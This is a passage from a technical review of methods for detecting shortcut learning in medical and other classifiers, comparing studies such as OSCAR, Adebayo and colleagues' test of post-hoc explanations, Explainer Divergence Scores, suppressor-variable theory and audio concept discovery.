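| Original | 3.1 years | 0.882 | −0.22 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | 0.901 | −0.67 |
| Balanced | Removed | 0.883 | 0.12, not significant |

The test detected the shortcut that the team had strengthened and found none in the balanced data. The AUROC was highest for the biased data, so choosing networks by accuracy alone would have selected the least fair ones.

The experiment also separates how strongly a network encodes age from how much it uses age. Brown and colleagues compared networks with an age error between 8.5 and 9.5 years, so all of them encoded age about equally strongly. Performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age in the networks trained on balanced data and by 47% in those trained on biased data.

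In another dataset, Brown and colleagues found that networks detecting an enlarged heart were less fair if they encoded race more strongly. Some versions were fairer than the ordinary network and just as accurate. In a skin-disease network, performance differed by up to 53% per decade of age, and patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than the others. But changing the encoding of age had no significant effect on fairness, so the team concluded that a shortcut did not cause the difference in performance.

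That conclusion is less secure than the others. The correlation for acne was −0.18 (p = 0.07), close to the −0.22 (p = 0.02) that had counted as a shortcut in the original X-ray data. The test also requires training many new networks, so its result describes a dataset and a training method. An individual network that a hospital has already bought could behave differently.

### Comparing attributions with those of a trait predictor

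*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* presents OSCAR, which tests one finished network. Like Achara and colleagues' method for finding several shortcuts at once, OSCAR compares the audited network (*T*) with a network trained to predict the trait (*S*) and a diagnostic network trained on balanced data (*B*). It calculates each region's median attribution rank across all the test images.

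Let *r*(*T*,*S*) be the correlation between the rankings of *T* and *S*. Once the ranking of *B* is allowed for, the partial correlation that remains is

ρ = [*r*(*T*,*S*) − *r*(*T*,*B*) *r*(*S*,*B*)] ÷ √{[1 − *r*(*T*,*B*)²] [1 − *r*(*S*,*B*)²]}.

If *r*(*T*,*S*) is 0.6, *r*(*T*,*B*) is 0.6 and *r*(*S*,*B*) is 0.5, ρ is 0.43, so the balanced network explains only part of the agreement.

The researchers trained networks to detect pleural effusion on 10,000 chest X-rays, of which only 25 showed men with effusion and 25 showed women without it. With sex as the trait, ρ was 0.90 to 0.92 for ResNet50 networks and 0.76 to 0.80 for InceptionV3 networks. It was 0.89 for a network that detected Alzheimer's disease on brain scans. As the researchers added more X-rays of men with effusion and women without it to the training data, ρ moved towards zero.

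A simple classifier could still predict sex from the inner layers after balancing. For ResNet50, its AUROC was 0.92 in the biased network and 0.91 in the balanced one, although ρ had changed greatly. For InceptionV3, the AUROC fell more, from 0.88 to 0.76.

OSCAR also produces a map of the regions that contribute most to ρ. To test these maps, the researchers reduced the weight of the highlighted regions inside the networks, both for the X-rays and for photographs of faces, where the task was to identify blond hair and the trait was gender. The table gives the accuracy for the combination of label and trait that the network handled worst.

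| Images and network | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Faces, ResNet50 | 21% | 75% |
| Faces, InceptionV3 | 17% | 38% |
| Chest X-rays, ResNet50 | 26% | 30% |
| Chest X-rays, InceptionV3 | 35% | 33% |

Suppressing regions helped a lot with faces but hardly at all with X-rays. The researchers think the signs of sex are spread across the chest, perhaps partly through the shadow of breast tissue. The position of an effusion also varies between patients, which makes it harder to choose regions to keep. OSCAR could detect the shortcut in the X-rays but could not find a region where it could be removed.

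A high ρ is still indirect evidence. Two networks can rely on the same region for different reasons, and the balanced network may itself use sex to some extent. The main experiments also used Grad-CAM, whose maps for ResNet50 have only 49 positions before being stretched over the image. Dividing the stretched map into hundreds of squares adds no information. The significance test shuffles these squares as if they were independent, so it probably overstates the certainty. For a trait such as sex, a more direct test is to score the network's diagnoses separately for men and women with and without the disease.

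## Whether explanations reveal shortcuts that nobody suspected

An auditor who suspects that a network relies on mains hum can add hum to clean recordings and count how many decisions change, but one with no suspicion must first notice something odd in the explanations. Most experiments do not test this, because the researchers already know which artefact they are looking for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested both situations in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* and found that explanations could often confirm a visible shortcut that the auditor already had in mind, but gave little help in discovering an unknown one. Much of the later work on this problem responds to their study.

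### Tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo and colleagues used three tasks: sorting children's hand X-rays into five stages of development from infancy to after puberty, grading arthritis on knee X-rays, and recognising ten breeds of dog. They planted an artefact in one class of training images, such as the hand X-rays of children before puberty. The artefact was a tag with the letters "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background.

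To check what a network had learned, the researchers added the artefact to images that the network had placed in other classes. They counted the network as biased if more than 85% of these images moved to the artefact's class, and as sound if fewer than 10% moved for every artefact and class. The experiment therefore left out networks that relied only partly on an artefact.

The team tested three families of explanation. The first was attribution maps, made with the gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. The second was TCAV, which measures how the diagnosis responds to a concept direction. The third ranks training images by their influence on a single prediction. For a test image *x*ₜ and a training image *x*ᵢ, the influence is

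−∇ℓ(*x*ₜ)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇ℓ(*x*ᵢ),

where ℓ is the loss, the gradients are with respect to the network's weights, and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. It estimates how the loss on the test image would change if the training image counted for more.

For attribution maps, the team measured visual similarity on a scale where 1 means identical. They made these comparisons:

| Measure | Maps compared | Meaning of a high score |
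|---|---|---|
| Known artefact | Biased network's map of an image with the artefact, and an ideal map marking only the artefact | The method finds the artefact |
| Unknown artefact | Biased and sound networks' maps of images without the artefact | Nothing would alert an auditor |
| False alarm | Sound network's map of an image with the artefact, and the same ideal map | The method marks an artefact that the network ignores |

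The next table gives the results for the bone-age networks. Adebayo and colleagues treat scores of 0.2–0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

| Method | Known tag | Known blur | Unknown tag | Unknown blur | False alarm, tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
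| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.61 |

All four methods marked the tag fairly well and the blur badly. The false alarms are more troubling, because an unbiased network's gradient map resembled the ideal tag map nearly as closely (0.56) as a biased network's did (0.65). For dog breeds, the unbiased network's map was even closer than the biased network's (0.76 versus 0.71).

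The scores for unknown artefacts are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that maps of ordinary images would not alert an auditor. The guided backpropagation results clearly support this, because the maps of biased and sound networks looked much alike. The gradient maps differed considerably, but maps can differ between any two retrained networks, as the ECG tests showed. The published scores do not compare two sound networks, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the shortcut.

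This measure also reflects an unusually hard case, because the auditor has only images without the artefact. Many images from the training hospital would normally contain the artefact, whether or not the auditor suspected it. The researchers who audited the COVID-19 networks, for example, had images that contained the laterality markers.

TCAV gave a similar result with fewer false alarms. Its scores differed significantly between biased and sound networks when the team tested the tag or the stripes as a concept, but not when they tested the blur. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, they found no significant difference for any artefact. They also tried ACE, which cuts images into segments and uses those as concepts, so that nobody has to name one. The segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the images and was ineffective for the stripes and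 the blur.

The ranking of training images worked when the test image contained the artefact, because more of the top-ranked images then contained it too. But the ranking could mislead an auditor who did not know about the artefact, because in biased networks more of the top-ranked images came from the correct class, which people usually take as a sign of a good network.

### What people noticed

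Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a network that classifies dog breeds for use. They answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned a randomly chosen group about possible artefacts, but not the others. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Sound network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Biased network, no warning | Biased network, warning |
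|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the biased network. Explanations may still have had some effect on unwarned participants, whose median rating of the biased network was 4 with no explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps or TCAV scores. Their median rating of the sound network stayed at 4. A drop from 4 to 3 is not a rejection, but it might prompt someone to investigate.

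A larger trial with clinicians was also discouraging. *The Hospitalist* reports that hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. Of these clinicians, 226 saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone. According to a summary of *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), a standard model with explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not make up for the harm.

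The explanations in that trial did expose the fault. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that they highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians saw this evidence but still did not recover from the bad predictions. However, they were diagnosing patients and had not been asked to audit the model, and nine cases gave them little opportunity to recognise a pattern.

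### Information that people may miss

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, tested whether explanations contain usable information about a shortcut even if people cannot see it. They replaced the human reader with a classifier. For each artefact, they trained 100 biased and 100 sound networks. The classifier learned from the explanations of 70 networks of each kind, labelled as biased or sound, and then classified explanations from the other 60 networks. Its accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, where 0.5 is chance.

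The measure comes from information theory. With equal numbers of both kinds, an ideal classifier would have an average loss, in bits, of

1 − *D*,

where *D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of explanations. *D* is 0 if biased and sound networks produce the same range of explanations, and 1 if their explanations never overlap. Real classifiers are rarely good enough for the formula to hold, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead.

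The pictures were computer-generated and showed simple flat and three-dimensional shapes. The artefacts were a small square in a corner, a vertical stripe and random noise over the whole picture.

| Artefact | Flat shapes: integrated gradients | Flat shapes: influential examples | Flat shapes: concepts | 3D shapes: integrated gradients | 3D shapes: influential examples | 3D shapes: concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
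| Square | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Stripe | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

Every score was above chance. The most surprising results came from explanation maps of pictures that lacked the artefact and belonged to classes unconnected with it. For three-dimensional shapes, the classifier still identified biased networks from these maps with at least 98% accuracy, although Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in them that would alert a person. For flat shapes, the accuracy was 59–69%.

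They also criticise the similarity scores that Adebayo and colleagues used. In a test with artificial maps, the score for known artefacts was 1.00 for an ideal map and 0.97 for random noise, while the EDS was 0.82 for the ideal map and 0.51 for the noise. Adebayo and colleagues had found almost no similarity between random images, so the scale seems to depend heavily on how the maps are prepared, which makes their absolute scores less informative than the differences between networks.

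The EDS result does not give an auditor a practical method, because the classifier needed 140 networks already labelled as biased or sound with respect to the same artefact. An auditor who has one finished ECG network and suspects no particular artefact has no such labelled networks. If the training data for the sound networks did not contain the artefact, the classifier might also have learned to detect networks trained on data containing it, whether or not they relied on it. A more useful experiment would train the classifier on some artefacts and test it on others.

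### Built-in explanations on chest X-rays

In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) had more success with chest X-rays, partly because they tested other methods. They trained networks to detect an enlarged heart and added a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanting obstruction to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive images. The test images contained these additions in the same proportion, so measuring accuracy could not expose the shortcut. When every positive image contained one, the AUROC was almost 1.

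The researchers applied five methods to an already trained ResNet50: guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM, LIME, SHAP, and Gifsplanation, which generates a version of the X-ray with the opposite diagnosis. They also trained Attri-Net, a network with built-in explanations. It generates a map for each disease, then calculates the diagnosis from that map by logistic regression.

Their main measure was

confounder sensitivity = artefact pixels among the highest-scoring 10% ÷ all artefact pixels.

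A random map would score about 0.1. They also compared the maps of each X-ray with and without the artefact, since the map ought to change if the diagnosis does.

SHAP and Attri-Net did best. SHAP was excellent at finding the tag but poor at finding the lines, probably because it scores whole segments of the image and a small tag fits inside one. Only Attri-Net marked the lines in a way a person could interpret. The gradient-based methods did poorly, as they had in the earlier study. Guided backpropagation marked the artefacts about equally often whether or not the training data contained them.

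Some of those apparent false alarms may have been correct. Sun and colleagues tested only images where adding the artefact changed the network's diagnosis. Even a network trained on clean X-rays must have responded to the artefact in those images, so a map that marked it could be faithful to the network's behaviour.

The experiment also does not show whether explanations can reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected, because the score requires someone to know where the artefact is and no human readers took part. Attri-Net also has a drawback for auditors, who often have to examine a network that someone else built. Training an Attri-Net on the same data might reveal that a shortcut is available, but the other network may not use it.

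### When a useful input is unrelated to the diagnosis

Some false alarms arise even if a map is faithful to the network. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, use a simple case with two inputs:

*x*₁ = *z* + η and *x*₂ = η.

Here *z* is the signal of interest and η is noise. In an ECG, *x*₁ could come from a chest electrode that records both the heart's signal and mains hum, and *x*₂ from a sensor that records only the hum. Let *z* be 1 in patients with infarction and −1 in everyone else. The best predictor is *x*₁ − *x*₂, which removes the hum and recovers *z* exactly.

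| Patient | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Output | Output without *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infarction, hum of 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| No infarction, hum of 3 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 2 |

The hum is equally common in both groups, so *x*₂ alone gives no information about the diagnosis. Yet the gradient is (1, −1), and a saliency map marks both inputs as equally important. Removing *x*₂ also changes the second patient's diagnosis, so a deletion test would flag it too. Wilming and colleagues prove the same for a more general case, in which the noise in the two inputs is only partly correlated. If the correlation is *c* and the standard deviations are *s*₁ and *s*₂, the best weights satisfy

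*w*₂ ÷ *w*₁ = −*c* × *s*₁ ÷ *s*₂,

so *x*₂ receives weight unless *c* is zero.

Statisticians call *x*₂ a suppressor variable. Whether it is "important" depends on the definition. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) argues that an important feature should have a statistical relationship with the label, not just influence on the model's output. The hum sensor only influences the output. A map that marks the sensor describes the calculation correctly, but an auditor would be wrong to conclude that the network uses hum as a sign of infarction. The network does depend on the sensor, so removing it would make the network worse, and the network could fail at a hospital where the sensor records a different hum.

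One remedy is to score each input by its covariance with the output. In the example, this gives 1 for *x*₁ and 0 for *x*₂. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the idea to nonlinear networks with a method called PatternLocal. PatternLocal first fits a simple linear model around one recording, as LIME does, then uses similar training recordings to calculate how each input varies with that model's output. In tests on artificial images with correlated noise, it gave fewer false positives than the other methods.

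Because this remedy relies on covariance with the output, it can also give positive scores to inputs that the network ignores. Suppose a network correctly diagnoses infarction from the ST segment, and hum is more common in infarction ECGs. The hum then varies with the output and gets a positive score, although removing it would not change the output. The method can help rule out suppressors, but the auditor still needs a flip test to show that the network uses the remaining inputs.

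### Importance or visual salience?

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether attribution maps respond to what a network has learned or simply to whatever stands out in the image. They made three versions of a dataset of 9,600 photographs, half of cats and half of dogs. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, so the watermark predicted the label. In the second, half of each class had it, and in the third, no image did. The team trained 25 convolutional networks on each version, using five data splits and five starting points.

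The networks trained on the uneven version learned the shortcut. Their AUROC was 0.92 when the watermark predicted the label, 0.79 when it was evenly spread and 0.86 when it was absent. Networks trained on the evenly spread version scored 0.89 in all three tests.

The researchers then compared maps of the same test photographs with and without the watermark. They measured

relative importance = average score of a watermark pixel ÷ average score of any pixel.

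The relative importance of the watermark's area was about 1 without the watermark and about 2 with it, regardless of which version of the data the network was trained on. The watermark's importance was highest for networks trained on data without watermarks. The maps also looked much like the output of a simple edge-detection filter, which does not use the network.

The table compares networks trained on the uneven and evenly spread versions. It gives the share of variation in relative importance that each factor explained. Deconvolution is a method related to guided backpropagation.

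| Method | Whether the test image had a watermark | Whether the watermark predicted the label in training |
|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 61% | 2% |
| Integrated gradients | 70% | 2% |
| GradientSHAP | 68% | 2% |
| LRP, ε-rule | 70% | 3% |
| LRP, αβ-rule | 67% | 3% |

The last column makes the maps look slightly worse than they are, because the total includes the large difference between images with and without the watermark. Without that difference, the training data would explain roughly 5–10% of the total. This is still far too little for an auditor to tell from one map whether a highlighted watermark is a shortcut.

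Clark and colleagues next reversed the colour code so that high numbers stood for dark pixels instead of bright ones. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks were about as accurate. But the bright watermark now lowered the importance that GradientSHAP and LRP with the ε-rule assigned to the area. It also lowered the importance assigned by integrated gradients in networks trained on images with watermarks. These methods depend strongly on the size of the input values, and they similarly assign more importance to tall waves on an ECG. Deconvolution and the αβ-rule still highlighted the watermark, which suggests that they respond more to edges.

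A second experiment changed the brightness of whole photographs of animals and vehicles. Again, every method except deconvolution gave the brightness channel more importance in brighter images, whether or not brightness had predicted the label in training.

The study is strong evidence against reading a bright spot on a map as proof of a shortcut. However, it covers only one type of network, with ordinary photographs and default settings. It also omits the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which do not multiply by the input and so could give less severe results. The results also suggest why Adebayo and colleagues found both successes and false alarms with the tag but little success with the blur. A tag has sharp edges, while blurring removes them.

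Clark and colleagues argue that researchers should re-examine earlier successes, including the case in which LRP highlighted source text on horse photographs. The classifier did use that text, as the test with the Ferrari picture had confirmed. But LRP might have highlighted the text even if the classifier had ignored it.

### Pooling explanations of sound recordings

The most promising recent result comes from audio. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) looked for shortcuts without telling the system what to find. They trained networks to recognise applause, dogs, birds, cars and liquids. For each sound, they built a version of the data in which it always occurred with another sound, such as applause with laughter.

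The method silences short stretches of a recording to find out which ones affect the prediction, and keeps the most important 10%. Six audio-language models describe these stretches. A language model then reads the descriptions of 30 recordings and lists sounds that recur in one class but not in the others. A sound stays on the list only if it comes up for at least three of the six audio models.

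Four of the five networks had learned to use the accompanying sound as a shortcut, judging by how much worse they did without it. The method identified three of these shortcuts: laughter for applause, male speech for cars, and speaking for liquids. For birds, where the shortcut was wind, it listed only "continuous sound". The fifth network recognised dogs without relying on the ticking clock in the recordings, and the method did not list a clock.

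That last result is the only real test for false alarms, and one correct result cannot establish a false-alarm rate. The networks trained on clean data also produced no mention of laughter or speech, but their recordings contained none.

The method also listed "crowd noise" and "beep" for a clean applause network. Bolaños and colleagues present these as unexpected shortcuts that nobody had planted. Crowd sounds were common in the applause recordings, and the beeps may have been fragments of music. But the researchers did not remove these sounds and retest the network, so it is unconfirmed that the network relies on them. An ECG version would also need a model that can describe electrical artefacts as readily as these models describe laughter.

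### How far the results apply to real shortcuts

Clark and colleagues and Cardozo and colleagues both tested integrated gradients, but their results seem to conflict. Clark and colleagues found that the maps barely depended on whether the network had learned a shortcut, while Cardozo and colleagues found that a classifier could detect the shortcut from the maps almost perfectly in some images. The likely reason is that Clark and colleagues reduced each map to the average importance of one area, whereas the classifier could use every pixel and learn from many networks. A map may therefore contain information about a shortcut in details that an auditor would overlook, while its brightest areas depend mostly on the image.

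Even a careful reader cannot tell from the map that the hum sensor is harmless, because the network really uses it. The auditor has to check separately whether the feature predicts the label in the training data. Traits such as a device's fingerprint may also have no distinctive location for the map to mark.

The clinical trial showed that human readers add their own errors, but its participants were busy with another task. An auditor who expects faults and compares hundreds of cases should do better. A language model that can run experiments might also do better, though the ones that found planted artefacts in ECG networks were told from the start that performance had dropped at a second hospital.

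Most of these tests use planted artefacts, which is the hardest limitation to overcome. Researchers choose artefacts that they can draw, locate and tie closely to one class, and those are probably easier to find than many real ones. Suppose a method finds 90% of shortcuts that occupy a definite place and 10% of those spread through a recording. It will find 74% of all real shortcuts if 80% of them have a definite place, but only 26% if 20% do. Nobody knows the true proportion, and the known cases are a poor guide because shortcuts that explanations miss are less likely to become known. The coronary occlusion study is a rare exception, in which a second set of control ECGs revealed a real shortcut that nobody had suspected.
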